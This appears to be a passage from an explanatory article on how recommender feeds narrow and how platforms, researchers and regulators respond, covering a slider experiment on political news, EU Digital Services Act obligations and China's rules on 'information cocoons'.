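A click that conflicts with an earlier instruction may mean the user has changed their mind, and a system that obeyed every instruction forever would accumulate mistakes. But the click may have been less deliberate than the instruction. Trattner's answer seems sensible. A platform can let a soft request such as "show less" adapt to later behaviour if it explains this, but an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated period unless the user changes it. In Omar's case, a month's pause on baking would be a filter applied after scoring,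 so no number of clicks could outweigh it. He could still find baking videos by searching.

Auditors could test such promises by adapting the TikTok method of copying accounts. They could give two copies of an account the same viewing history, exclude a topic on the first, then use direct links to watch a few videos about that topic on both. If the topic returned to the first account's recommendations before the stated date, the exclusion would have failed.

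### What happened when news readers got sliders

Liu and colleagues tested whether giving users more control leads to a wider range of political news. They recruited 102 Americans in late 2021 and asked each to vote 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half could only vote. The other half also had two adjustable sliders for each of eleven topics, such as guns and taxes. One slider showed the political slant of the system's current top-ranked articles, and the other showed how many of those articles were on that topic.

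The researchers rated articles from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative) and measured each person's 200 highest-ranked articles at the start and end.

| Change during the session | With sliders | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Average political position | +0.29 | −0.10 |
| Average distance from the centre | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Political diversity (0 to 1) | −0.17 | −0.16 |

The average person's list started on the liberal side, so the rise of 0.29 was a move towards the centre. But among people whose lists began with the least extreme articles, those with sliders moved towards more extreme ones.

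Political diversity fell by almost the same amount in both groups, so the sliders don't explain the fall, but they didn't prevent it either. A list can become both more moderate and less diverse, for example if only centrist articles remain in it.

Participants with sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less. They rated the diversity of their articles about as highly as people without sliders did. The clearest change in awareness came when the researchers showed the votes-only group a chart of the political positions of the articles they had seen, after which their diversity ratings dropped substantially. A platform could offer such a chart without asking users to adjust twenty-two sliders.

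These results are tentative. Each group had only 51 people, divided into three subgroups of about 17. None of the differences between the groups' changes meets the paper's stricter threshold, which adjusts for its many tests. An hour-long experiment also can't show whether people would keep using sliders at home. Many people never open their settings, so a service that relies on controls alone will leave most narrow feeds as they are.

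### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order content, it must let users choose between them where they see that content. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.

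Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act are broader. The largest services must assess the systemic risks they create, including risks to civic discourse, media pluralism, children and mental health, and how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. They must then reduce the risks, for example by testing and changing their algorithms. The Act sets no minimum range of topics. A narrow feed becomes a legal problem only if it contributes to one of these risks, so regulators need evidence of harm, which is still scarce.

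Enforcement has so far concentrated on other features of recommenders. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing its highly personalised recommender, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. An Amsterdam court dealt more directly with users' choices in October 2025, in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. It ruled that when a Dutch user chose a feed without profiling, Facebook and Instagram had to respect that choice instead of switching the user back to the profiled feed.

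The Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend that platforms let children reset their recommendations completely and permanently, and that children's feedback have lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether a platform protects minors as the Act requires. Trattner would extend this principle to adults, perhaps through the planned Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission was still preparing in November 2026.

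A feed without profiling may be wider in some ways and narrower in others. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's chronological feed contained more news but showed Democrats a smaller share of conservative posts. A list of the most popular items also avoids profiling, but Spotify's podcast experiment suggests that it can concentrate everyone's attention on the same few shows. Article 38 lets people opt out of personalisation, but whether they then see a wider range depends on what the platform offers instead.

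### China's rules on "information cocoons"

China regulates narrowing more directly. Its Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, in force since March 2022, require platforms to offer either a version that doesn't use personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. Platforms must also let users select or delete the tags that describe them. The provisions encourage platforms to remove repetitive content and break up runs of similar items, which is close to what a diversification method does.

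From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies ran a campaign to regulate recommendation algorithms. One of its first aims was to tackle "information cocoons", the Chinese term for narrow, self-reinforcing feeds. The agencies told platforms to stop pushing highly similar content and to make recommendations more varied.

The same provisions require platforms to uphold "mainstream" values, so a feed could cover more topics without showing a wider range of opinions, if it presents each topic from an approved point of view.

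It is hard to tell how much the campaign changed. In an audit published in 2026, Zhao and colleagues still found that the number of categories on Bilibili fell as two simulated viewers used it. There are no matching figures from before the campaign, so the decline could be smaller than it used to be, or the same. A regulator could measure the effect of its next campaign by running identical test accounts, with controls, for a few weeks before announcing it and again several months after it ends.
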